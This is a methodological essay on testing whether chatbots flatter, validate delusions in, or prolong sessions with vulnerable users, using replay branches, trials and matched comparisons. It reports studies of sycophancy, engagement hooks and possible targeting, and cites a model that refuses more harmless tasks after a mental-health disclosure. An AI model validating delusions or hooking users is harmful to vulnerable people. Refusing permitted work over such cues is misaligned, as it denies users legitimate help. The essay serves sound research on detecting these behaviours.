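| Analyse the first turns separately | No gap | A gap, if signs of susceptibility are already visible | No gap in harmful replies, but perhaps more hooks |
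| Model the chance of continuing after each reply | They continue more often after any kind of reply, but don't get more hooks | No particular pattern | They get more hooks, and hooks make them more likely to continue |
| Randomise session limits | An earlier limit narrows the gap in harmful replies | A gap remains before the limit | An earlier limit narrows the gap in harmful replies |

More than one explanation can be true of the same chatbot, and each check has its own weaknesses.

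Comparing replies at the same turn avoids the error in the opening example, but the people still talking at turn 200 aren't a random sample of those who started. Suppose that in half of all conversations 20 percent of replies are harmful throughout, because the chatbot happened to begin in a flattering tone, and that in the other half 5 percent are harmful throughout. The average at the start is 12.5 percent. If 80 percent of the flattering conversations and 20 percent of the others reach turn 50, the average among those remaining is 17 percent, although no conversation got worse. An investigator should therefore also follow individual conversations to see whether the replies within them change.

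Looking only at the first turns avoids most of this selection, since the chatbot has had little chance to prolong the conversation. A gap in the first reply can't result from the length of that conversation, though memory may carry over effects from earlier conversations. But finding no gap is little evidence against targeting if the signs of susceptibility appear later, as they did in one version of the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

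To detect prolonging, the investigator can estimate the chance that a user continues after each reply:

log-odds(continue after reply t) = a(t) + b × hook + c × susceptible + d × (hook × susceptible).

The term a(t) lets the chance of continuing change with the turn number, while "hook" and "susceptible" are 1 or 0. If c is positive, susceptible users are more likely to continue when the chatbot uses no hook. If d is positive, hooks have a stronger effect on susceptible users. Neither result establishes targeting, because a chatbot that used hooks equally with everyone could produce both. The investigator must also check whether the chatbot uses hooks more often with susceptible users at the same turn and after the same kind of request.

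Unlike the regression on the 19 chat logs, this model doesn't use a conversation's eventual length to describe a message's position. Its results can still be misleading if a user's mood affects both the reply and the decision to stay. A company could address this by randomly removing hooks from some replies and checking whether the users who receive those replies leave sooner.

Even a small increase in the chance that a user continues can make sessions much longer. If the chance of continuing is 98 percent after every reply, a conversation has 50 replies on average, and at 99 percent it has 100. A hook that adds one percentage point could therefore double the average length of a session, and a small study might well miss a one-point increase.

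A company can measure how much harm depends on long sessions by randomly stopping some conversations after 50 replies, letting others continue to 150, and comparing the harm in each set. In the opening example, stopping everyone at 50 would bring both user groups' rates to 5 percent. This would happen whether vulnerable users had chosen long sessions or the chatbot had prolonged them, so the company would still need to analyse which users get hooks.

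People can also get around a limit by opening a new conversation. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues pasted the same ritual message into several conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. The company should therefore analyse everyone by the limit it assigned them, even if they evaded it, and count the replies in their later conversations.

A hard limit could cut off someone in the middle of a crisis. A gentler option would be to randomly vary when users see break reminders, which ChatGPT already shows during very long sessions.

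## Separating the user's messages from the model's response

Two conversations of the same length can still turn out very differently, because an extreme message can draw an extreme reply, which may prompt an even more extreme message.

Suppose a grader rates the grandiosity of each message from 0 to 10, and the chatbot's reply always rates one point higher than the message it answers. Anna keeps writing 1s and getting 2s. Mark writes a 1 and gets a 2, writes a 3 and gets a 4, then writes a 5 and gets a 6. By the third exchange, Mark is getting a 6 while Anna is still getting a 2, although the chatbot follows the same rule for both.

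### Why a transcript rarely shows who led

At least three stories fit Mark's six numbers:

- Mark is becoming manic and would have written a 1, a 3 and a 5 whatever the chatbot replied.
- Mark goes one point above whatever he has just read. If the chatbot had stayed at 0, he would have stayed at 1.
- The chatbot goes a point higher only with users who seem ill, and would merely have matched anyone else.

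The transcript is identical in all three cases. They differ only in what would have happened if Mark or the chatbot had written something else. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, points out that even calling a reply sycophantic is a claim about what the same model would have written to a user with a different stance.

A study can remove the effect of the user's reactions by fixing his messages in advance. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. In the messages, a stressed and sleepless man slides from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat his situation as a clinical problem on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did.

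The man's messages followed a fixed script, so he escalated at the same pace with every model. Differences in the replies must come from the models or from chance, which can't be ruled out because each model had only one conversation. An escalating user therefore doesn't force a chatbot to go along with him. But the researchers had no second script without the signs of illness, so the results can't show whether any model treated him worse because of those signs.

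### Four paths of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to work out who influenced whom from the order of the messages. They used 390,447 messages from the donated logs of the 19 harmed users discussed earlier. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that the writer seemed to believe something impossible or highly implausible and was not joking or writing fiction. By this measure, 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' endorsed a delusion.

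The researchers distinguish four paths along which one delusional message can make later ones more likely:

- Mirroring: the user's messages influence the chatbot's.
- Reinforcement: the chatbot's messages influence the user's.
- Entrenchment: the user's messages influence the user's own later messages.
- Self-consistency: the chatbot's messages influence the chatbot's own later messages.

Their statistical model treats each delusional message as a push that fades. For a message from the user, it is

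log-odds(message endorses a delusion) = baseline + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂.

Here z₁ is a fading count of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is a fading count of the user's. Before each new message from the user, the statistical model adds any new delusional messages to the counts and then shrinks each count by a fixed proportion. The β values set how large an effect each count has. The chatbot's messages follow an equation of the same form. Baselines and β values can differ from person to person, but the rates of fading are the same for everyone.

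The table gives the average estimates. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before the influence falls by half. The odds column, calculated from the estimates, shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that the influenced speaker's next message will endorse a delusion. The last column gives the accumulated influence, in log-odds, averaged over messages.

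| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life | Effect on odds at next message | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring (user to chatbot) | 5.68 | 0.46 turns | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement (chatbot to user) | 1.25 | 0.81 turns | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Entrenchment (user to user) | 1.01 | 2.40 turns | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Self-consistency (chatbot to chatbot) | 1.25 | 2.52 turns | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

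One delusional message from the user more than triples the odds that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion, but by the third reply it raises them by only about 6 percent. The chatbot's own delusional messages still raise the odds by about 74 percent three replies later. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion. At about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier messages had raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold, while users' own earlier messages had that much effect at only 2.8 percent of users' messages.

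Much of this difference comes from how often the chatbots endorsed delusions rather than from the effect of each message. Summed over all later turns, a delusional message from a chatbot influences its own later messages only about 1.3 times as much as one from a user does, but the chatbots' messages endorsed delusions nearly twice as often. When we look at how each speaker influences the other, a single delusional message from the user has the larger total effect. But the chatbots wrote more than twice as many delusional messages, so their average accumulated influence on the users is larger than the reverse, though the difference is not statistically clear.

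### Why time order is weak evidence of cause

To test whether the chatbots affected the users, the researchers removed the reinforcement path and refitted the model, so that the chatbot could echo the user but never change what the user wrote. This version fitted the data much worse. The statistic comparing the two versions was 2,988, and it would rarely exceed about 8 if the chatbots had no effect.

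A chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next message, even after accounting for what the user wrote before. Statisticians call this Granger causality. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish causation, because something missing from the statistical model may influence both the user and the chatbot. They consider it unethical to run an experiment that provokes such episodes.

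An invented example shows how large the error could be. Mark alternates between long calm phases and equally long manic ones, and nothing the chatbot writes affects him. He endorses a delusion in 60 percent of his manic messages and 5 percent of his calm ones. The chatbot picks up on his phase from the rest of the conversation, and endorses a delusion in 80 percent of its replies during manic phases and 5 percent during calm ones. When Mark's last message contained no delusion but the chatbot's reply endorses one, his next message endorses one 53 percent of the time. When neither does, his next message endorses one 9 percent of the time. This gap looks like a large effect of the chatbot on Mark, but it arises only because his messages and the chatbot's replies both depend on his phase. The fading count of Mark's own messages would account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

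Labelling errors can have a similar effect. The language model that labelled the messages missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. If it misses one of Mark's delusional messages but flags the chatbot's reply echoing it, the delusion appears to start with the chatbot. The labelling model also used the three preceding messages as context for each label, so the same misreading could affect several labels in a row and make influence seem to last longer.

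The chatbot's behaviour probably still has some effect on users. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle experiment, the chatbot behaviour people were randomly assigned affected how confident they became. But the strengths in the table are not measured causal effects.

### Why influence on the user doesn't establish targeting

Targeting depends on why the chatbot gave a reply, but the reinforcement path would describe only how that reply affects the user, even if every estimate were causal. In the second story about Mark, the chatbot causes his whole escalation while applying the same rule to him as to Anna.

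Strong self-consistency doesn't require a vulnerable user either. Huang, Choshen and colleagues studied ordinary conversations about topics such as maths, coding and business in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They found that models rely too heavily on their own past replies, so errors and quirks of style spread from one turn to the next. When one user asked for a different way to plot data, the model carried over a setting from its earlier code that introduced a bug. A chatbot that has called Mark's equation brilliant once may keep doing so for the same reason.

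Targeting would have to appear as a difference in the chatbot's behaviour, such as a higher baseline or stronger mirroring with more susceptible users. The estimates vary a good deal from person to person. Mirroring strength averages 5.68, with a standard deviation of 2.39. For someone one standard deviation below the average, a delusional message roughly doubles the odds that the next reply endorses a delusion, while for someone one standard deviation above, it multiplies them by about six.

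Mehta and colleagues were surprised that the strength of chatbots' influence on users varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Relative to their averages, though, mirroring (42 percent) and reinforcement (50 percent) vary about equally.

A sample of 19 users is too small to show why a chatbot mirrored some of them more than others. Ten mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight. The users may also have differed in their saved memory, custom instructions and interest in role play. With 19 users, a correlation between mirroring and any one of these factors has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four. The logs also include no unharmed users for comparison.

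### How bots separated YouTube's influence from its users' choices

Critics have similarly accused YouTube of drawing people toward extreme videos through its recommendations. Viewing records can't settle this because they reflect both the recommendations and the viewers' own tastes. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts that copied real people.

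They took viewing histories from a panel that tracked the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans. For each of 125 selected histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the real person's history. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the top sidebar recommendation, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

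The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that kept copying the real person. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist videos and widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Predominantly far-right histories made up only 1.12 percent of the sample from which the researchers drew. YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than the videos these viewers went on to choose for themselves, even though their concentrated viewing had looked like an effect of the recommendations.

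In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 moderate videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. They stayed on the homepage longer, especially for bots with a longer far-right history.

The researchers limit their conclusions to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Because the design holds the first 60 videos fixed, it also can't show whether earlier recommendations helped form the tastes that the real viewers then acted on.

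### Replaying and branching a conversation

A tester can adapt this design to chatbots. A YouTube bot only has to click on a video, but a chatbot's user has to write something, so the tester prepares the messages in advance:

1. Choose a real conversation and a turn at which to stop. Load everything up to that turn into the same version of the model, including any memory, profile text and standing instructions.
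2. Make several copies, or branches. Send the user's real next message in one branch and a neutral message in another, such as "Is my equation likely to be right?"
3. Do the same with other people's conversations about similar claims, and send exactly the same messages, word for word, after each history.
4. Collect many replies for every combination of history and message.
5. Have graders score the replies without telling them which history came before.

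The fourth step matters because replies vary by chance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited single replies in recorded conversations and let the model continue. They repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects. Even with the randomness setting at zero, only 43 of the 60 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

Suppose the tester stops Anna's and Mark's conversations at the fiftieth message and adds a version of Mark's in which every earlier chatbot reply reads only "Acknowledged". The invented figures show how often the next reply endorses the equation without good reason.

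| History | Neutral message: "Is my equation likely to be right?" | Escalated message: "It will change history. Tell me I'm right." |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 5% | 25% |
| Mark's, with the chatbot's replies blanked out | 8% | 35% |
| Mark's, complete | 15% | 55% |

In the original transcripts, Anna asked the neutral question and Mark sent the escalated message, so the gap between them is 50 percentage points. The table divides it into three parts:

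- The message accounts for 20 points, because the rate rises from 5 to 25 percent when Anna's history stays the same and only the message changes.
- The history accounts for 10 points, because the rate rises from 5 to 15 percent when the neutral question stays the same and only the history changes.
- The combination accounts for the remaining 20 points, because the two separate effects would bring the rate only to 35 percent, not 55.

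If the chatbot responded only to the latest message, all three rows would be the same. The middle row splits the history effect in two. With the neutral question, Mark's earlier messages raise the rate by 3 points, and restoring the chatbot's replies adds another 7.

The combined part might suggest that the chatbot is especially responsive to Mark when he escalates, but that depends on the scale. The escalated message multiplies Anna's odds by 6.3, and Mark's history multiplies the odds for the neutral question by 3.4. Applying both multipliers predicts a rate of about 53 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the combined part to explain. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

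The branches can also run for more than one reply. A branch in which the user only writes "Go on" is the closest equivalent to clicking the top recommendation. If it stays calmer than the branch with Mark's real messages, then the escalation came partly from his messages and not only from the chatbot's momentum. To measure how quickly the chatbot drops an earlier theme, the tester can send the same ten neutral messages after each history and see when the replies become alike. The estimates by Mehta and colleagues imply that about 7 percent of the chatbot's influence on itself should remain after ten replies without a delusion.

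### What existing replays have found

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 passages of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 delusional users. At each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point, scored its reply, and discarded the reply before continuing.

The same messages got worse replies when more of the conversation history came before them. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of cases, and in 41.1 percent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Part of this rise could be due to a difference in the conversations tested, since only long ones had 350 earlier messages to add.

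The researchers also adjusted for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way. In that analysis, every 100 extra messages went with a rise of about 4 percentage points in delusional replies but no clear change in sycophancy. Earlier behaviour of the same kind therefore doesn't account for the whole effect of history.

However, replays can differ sharply from the original conversations. GPT-4o produced delusional replies 50.3 percent of the time in the replay, compared with 86.2 percent in the original transcripts, most of which came from some version of GPT-4o. The researchers had picked passages with harmful original replies, so new replies were likely to look better on average. The original chatbots may also have had memory, instructions or model versions that the replay lacked. Testers should therefore compare replayed branches with each other, never with the original transcript.

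Li and colleagues tested the effect of a model's own replies more directly, though on tasks such as coding and maths. They replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. In 264 conversations chosen to check the effect of length, this raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, scores rose by 0.068, so the shorter history didn't explain the improvement. This is better evidence of cause than the order of messages in a log, because the researchers changed the replies. The average gain was smaller in the full set of 2,973 conversations, at 0.027. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse without its earlier replies, so an investigator has to test the chatbot in question.

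### What a history effect leaves unresolved

If the same neutral question gets a worse reply after Mark's history than after Anna's, something in his history is responsible, but the comparison doesn't show what. His history contains signs of illness, requests for praise, a grander version of the theory and fifty messages' worth of flattery from the chatbot. The reply is cue-dependent only if the signs of illness made it worse, and testing that requires a matched comparison.

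Blanking out the chatbot's replies can hide earlier targeting. Suppose the chatbot began to praise Mark's equation at turn 10 because he mentioned that he wasn't sleeping, and then stuck to what it had written. Blanking out the old replies in a branch at turn 50 would remove most of the effect, and the tester might conclude that the chatbot was only staying consistent with its earlier replies, as it would with any user. Branching at several turns, starting before the first harmful reply, makes this mistake less likely.

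The neutral question may also fail to reveal targeting. If a chatbot has learned to validate susceptible users only when they ask for reassurance, it will answer a factual question the same way after both histories. The tester should therefore include at least one message that asks for reassurance in ordinary words.

Finally, replay keeps the user's messages fixed. Li and colleagues point out that a real user might have written something different if the model had replied differently. A branch can show how the chatbot would have answered a calmer Mark, but not whether a more careful chatbot would have kept him calm.

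## Estimating differences in susceptibility

Even if Anna and Mark got the same replies, those replies might hurt Mark more. He may believe them more readily, have nobody at home to contradict them, or already be close to a manic episode. Susceptibility is the last factor in the harm formula, and we can't measure it from ordinary use, because someone who ends up worse off may also have received worse replies. Experimenters have to control the chatbot's behaviour and compare how much the same behaviour changes different people.

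### What a trial has to compare

Suppose researchers randomly give some people a sycophantic chatbot and the rest a more critical one, after measuring everyone's loneliness. They can then estimate

outcome = a + b × sycophantic + c × lonely + d × (sycophantic × lonely),

where "sycophantic" and "lonely" are 1 or 0. The sycophantic chatbot changes the outcome by b for people who aren't lonely and by b + d for people who are, so d measures the difference in susceptibility. The term c measures how differently lonely people fare with the critical chatbot. If c is large and d is zero, lonely people do worse than others, but sycophancy affects both groups equally. A survey that finds lonely chatbot users in poor health can't separate c from d.

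Researchers can fix the chatbot's behaviour strictly or loosely. If everyone reads the same prepared text, any difference in its effect must come from the readers. If people chat freely with a chatbot that has fixed instructions, lonely people may write different messages and get different replies, in which case d will also include the effect of those replies. But people probably care less about a prepared text on a stranger's problem than about a conversation on their own problem.

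### Two experiments on advice about conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports one experiment of each kind. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes, such as having announced a pregnancy three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. They then read a prepared reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit users, who had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

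Compared with replies that told people they were wrong, sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of how right they had been by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They lowered people's willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Neither experiment had a neutral chatbot, so someone whose ratings differ a lot between the two conditions might be unusually sensitive to criticism rather than to flattery.

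The researchers tested whether these effects varied with age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI and experience with it. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one difference remained. In the first experiment, people who viewed AI more favourably were more likely to think they were in the right after a sycophantic reply (d = 0.31 for each step on the attitude scale). The second experiment did not confirm this difference.

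Judging by the published p-values, the researchers ran 21 or 22 such tests for each of six outcomes, so chance alone would produce six or seven apparently significant results per experiment. They found eight in the first and four in the second. One result appeared in both experiments. Sycophancy reduced willingness to repair the conflict more among people who viewed AI favourably, by almost the same amount each time (−0.21 and −0.20 per step). This result did not survive the correction in either experiment, but it is worth testing again in a new sample.

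Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not just vulnerable people. Their data show that the effect isn't confined to a tiny minority. If only 2 percent of participants had responded, a maximum shift of six points each would have moved the average by only 0.12 points. But the experiments can't show that vulnerable people are no more susceptible than others, because they didn't measure loneliness, attachment or mental health. The closest trait measured was neuroticism, which made no significant difference to the effect even before the correction.

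The experiments were also too small to detect many differences. Suppose a trait split the participants in the live conversations into equal halves. Judging roughly from the confidence interval (0.81 to 1.26 points), the experiment would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in effect between the halves only if that difference was at least about 0.64 points, which is well over half the average effect. For a group of 2 percent, or 16 people, to give the same chance of detection, the effect on them would have to be more than three times as large as on everyone else. The rating scale is too short to show an effect that large, since people in the comparison group already averaged about 4 out of 7.

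### Agreement or warmth?

A trial can also mislead if its two chatbots differ in more than sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a short questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot seems, covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots that people rated as more sycophantic also struck them as more empathetic, so someone who responds strongly to a sycophantic chatbot may be responding to its apparent empathy.

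In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of agreement from that of warmth by writing each prepared reply in both a friendly and a machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Agreement therefore seems to matter more than warmth in a single reply about an imagined dispute.

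### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Warmth may matter more over time. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed feelings and sought friendship.

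The researchers controlled how friendly the model was with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they scaled by different amounts and added to the model's internal activity. This holds behaviour steadier than written instructions do. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models following written instructions moved by about 4. The researchers varied friendliness rather than sycophancy, but the model's score on sycophancy tests rose with its friendliness.

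When each week's conversations ended, people with the friendlier versions were 6.0 points sadder on a 100-point scale than people with the colder versions. They also felt 10.3 points more understood and said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. These effects peaked at a moderate dose. In a separate study of 1,506 people, a single session had no significant effect on interest in AI companionship a month later.

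The friendlier versions had no discernible effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). But an average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a small group. If the friendlier chatbots had lowered emotional health by two standard deviations in 2 percent of people and had no effect on the rest, the average would have fallen by only 0.04 standard deviations.

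Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness, depression and anxiety before the trial. In the main text, they adjust for people's starting scores when estimating effects on health, but report no test of whether the friendlier chatbots affected lonely or depressed people more. This adjustment makes the estimate of the average effect more precise, but it doesn't estimate d.

The researchers found that over the month, 23 percent of participants came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder each week when the conversations ended, which they treat as a sign of dependency. This pattern isn't enough to identify susceptible people, because the published figures imply that it appeared in about 21 percent of people with the colder versions and 25 percent of those with the friendlier ones. Most of the people who showed it with a friendlier version would probably have shown it with a colder one too,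 and the trial can't identify the extra 4 in every 100.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which 183 participants either talked to an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Participants who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This may reflect a difference in susceptibility, but the researchers did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, so something else about these participants may explain the larger effects.

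### Why "more susceptible" depends on the scale

Two researchers with the same data can disagree about who is more susceptible. Suppose a trial gives these invented results:

| | Ordinary users | Vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm with the critical chatbot | 1% | 10% |
| Serious harm with the sycophantic chatbot | 2% | 20% |
| Relative effect | Risk doubles | Risk doubles |
| Absolute effect | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
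| People exposed for each extra case | 100 | 10 |

The two groups are equally susceptible in relative terms, but the vulnerable users are ten times as susceptible in absolute terms. A regression on the percentages would give a d of 9 percentage points, while a regression on their logarithms would give a d of zero. If the ordinary users' risk had tripled to 3 percent, they would be more susceptible than the vulnerable users in relative terms but still less susceptible in absolute terms.

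The absolute scale is the right one for questions about how concentrated harm is, because the harm formula counts the harm itself. The relative effect is more useful for predicting the effect in a group with a different starting risk, if we can assume that the relative effect stays the same. Kirk and colleagues report their dependency result as an odds ratio of 1.28 and as one extra case for every 23 people. With the same odds ratio, there would be one extra case for every 16 people in a group where half would show the pattern anyway, and one for every 76 in a group where only 5 percent would.

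Rating scales create a similar problem. If flattery moves Anna's confidence in her equation from 3 to 5 out of 7 and Mark's from 6 to 7, Anna looks twice as susceptible, but Mark had only one point left to gain. Trials that measure confidence may therefore underestimate the effect on people who already hold a firm false belief. Researchers should choose the scale in advance and report both each group's results in the condition without sycophancy and the effect of sycophancy on that group.

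### Why some people may be more exposed to validation

The trials provide little evidence about mental illness, so the reasons for expecting a difference come mostly from clinical theory. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop in which a user's false belief and a chatbot's validation strengthen each other. They think this can happen to anyone, but that some people are at greater risk. The table separates the reasons they give from the steps that remain hypotheses.

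| Group | Basis for concern | Hypothesis about chatbots | Factor it would raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychosis | Research links psychosis to forming confident beliefs on little evidence | They accept a chatbot's validation too readily | Susceptibility |
| People with autistic traits | They may be more inclined to see human qualities in machines | They trust chatbots more and use them in place of difficult human contact | Susceptibility and exposure |
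| People with insecure attachment or social anxiety | A chatbot can't reject them and has no needs of its own | They withdraw from people who could correct their beliefs | Exposure and susceptibility |
| Isolated people | Psychiatric patients are more often lonely, and loneliness goes with heavier chatbot use | They talk to chatbots longer and see them as more human | Mainly exposure |

Users who accept validation too readily could be much more susceptible. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' work needed a lead of 12 misleading claims to become almost certain of a falsehood, but a user who gave every claim twice the proper weight would need a lead of only 6.

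Much of this account is untested, and Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of it speculative. Two of them have seen patients with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use seemed to follow this pattern. They also simulated 300 conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot, and found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows how that model reacts to paranoid text, but it doesn't establish how ill people react to chatbots. There is also little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to sway. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and how conscious they thought it was mattered less.

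*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases are unknown, so the cases can't show which conditions make people more susceptible. The paper also objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This objection is less serious because it is mainly about the name. Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand.

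Reports from clinicians have a similar weakness. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* describes an American Psychological Association survey in which 36 percent of psychologists said they had patients who depended on a chatbot, and 15 percent said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, so they don't show what share of patients is affected. If each psychologist had 50 patients, and each of the 15 percent had one patient with distorted thinking or delusions, only 0.3 percent of patients would be affected.

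The same article describes a hypothesis that sycophancy, imitation of the user's language and personalisation combine to draw people into delusions. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave half their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, which mostly made no difference to the outcomes they measured. So personalisation alone may have little effect on ordinary users within a month, though it could still matter for someone with a developing delusion.

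Dohnány and colleagues speculate that the disordered language of some people with psychosis or mania may be so unlike a chatbot's training data that the chatbot gives unusual and harmful replies. This difference would lie in the replies rather than the user. It would be cue-dependent, but it would not be targeting, because the chatbot would not have learned such replies from these users' approval.

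### Who is missing from the trials

People at the highest risk hardly appear in these trials. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, and few people having a psychotic episode are likely to complete a month of daily online tasks.

The trials were also short compared with the reported cases. Participants in the month-long trial had 21 sessions of up to 10 minutes, or at most three and a half hours in total. Mark could easily exceed that in one night. The trials mostly measured feelings and intentions, such as sadness at the end of the week or willingness to apologise. Patient-record studies do count illness, but they don't control what the chatbot wrote.

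Trials would be more informative if more of their participants were vulnerable. In the example with 1 and 10 percent starting risks, a trial would need about 2,300 ordinary users in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling, but only about 200 vulnerable ones. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers give psychotic patients a chatbot that flatters them, but researchers could randomly offer a less sycophantic chatbot to some patients who already use one. If this helped the patients more than it helped other users, that would be evidence that they are more susceptible, at least if the two groups had been getting similar replies before.

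### What differences in susceptibility predict

If susceptibility alone explains why vulnerable users suffer more, they should get the same replies as other users who make the same requests at the same stage of a conversation, and still come to more harm. If their replies are also worse, susceptibility can't be the whole explanation.

Even if a trial finds that some people are more susceptible, commercial chatbots may still be targeting them. Researchers decide how the chatbot behaves in a trial, so the results can't show how a commercial chatbot treats the same people. Greater susceptibility could even make targeting more likely, if the people most harmed by flattery also reward it most.

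In live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher for quality, and no measured trait reliably changed this preference. As in the payoff example, training on such ratings would favour flattering everyone. But a company's feedback data could look different if lonely or ill users value flattery more than others do. The researchers measured neither loneliness nor illness.

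## Changing only the signs of susceptibility

The most direct test of whether a chatbot's replies are cue-dependent is a matched comparison, which changes only the signs of susceptibility and keeps the request, the earlier conversation and the length the same. The tester examines only the replies, so it doesn't matter how badly a reply would hurt the reader.

### The quantity to estimate

For a single request, the effect of the signs is

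chance of a harmful reply with the signs − chance of a harmful reply with neutral text in their place.

Suppose Mark asks whether to quit his job to work on his equation. In one version he adds that he hasn't slept for four days, and in the other that he has lived in the same flat for four years. If 15 percent of replies to the first version and 10 percent of replies to the second encourage him to quit, the effect is 5 percentage points. The tester then averages this effect over many requests.

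The remark about the flat is included because any personal detail can change a reply. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave eight models 176 harmless tasks to complete with software tools. With no information about the user, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent of them. When the message began with a short bio about an office job, films and travel, it refused 38.1 percent. When the bio ended with "I have a mental health condition", it refused 46.0 percent. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would attribute the whole 18-point rise to the disclosure, although the bio without it accounted for more than half.

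Other studies use different controls for the same purpose. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) put 50 questions to a model in three versions: with no identity mentioned, with the user described as straight, and with the user described as LGBTQIA+. Comparing the last two separates the response to a particular identity from the response to any disclosure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that matching profiles raised inappropriate agreement, and also tested the profile of a character chosen to be as different as possible. For Mark, a good control might be a physical illness, which is just as personal and serious but is little evidence of how easily he is swayed.

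### Choosing the signs

Signs of susceptibility can reach the model in several ways, and each can change something else by accident.

| Kind of sign | Example for Mark | What else it may change | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trait | "I'm easily talked into things." | It may sound like a request for caution | Add an equally personal neutral trait to the other version |
| Writing style | Breathless sentences and words in capitals | The message may become more insistent or harder to follow | Ask readers whether both versions request the same thing |
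| Stored memory | A note that he has bipolar disorder | The product may ignore the note or send him to a different model | Check that the note and the same model were in use |
| Earlier disclosure | Three messages ago, he wrote that he had stopped sleeping | The chatbot's answer to the disclosure becomes part of the conversation | Insert the same prewritten answer in both versions |

Inserting a prewritten answer can hide flattery that began with the disclosure, as can blanking out the chatbot's replies in a replay. The tester should therefore also score the chatbot's own reply to the disclosure.

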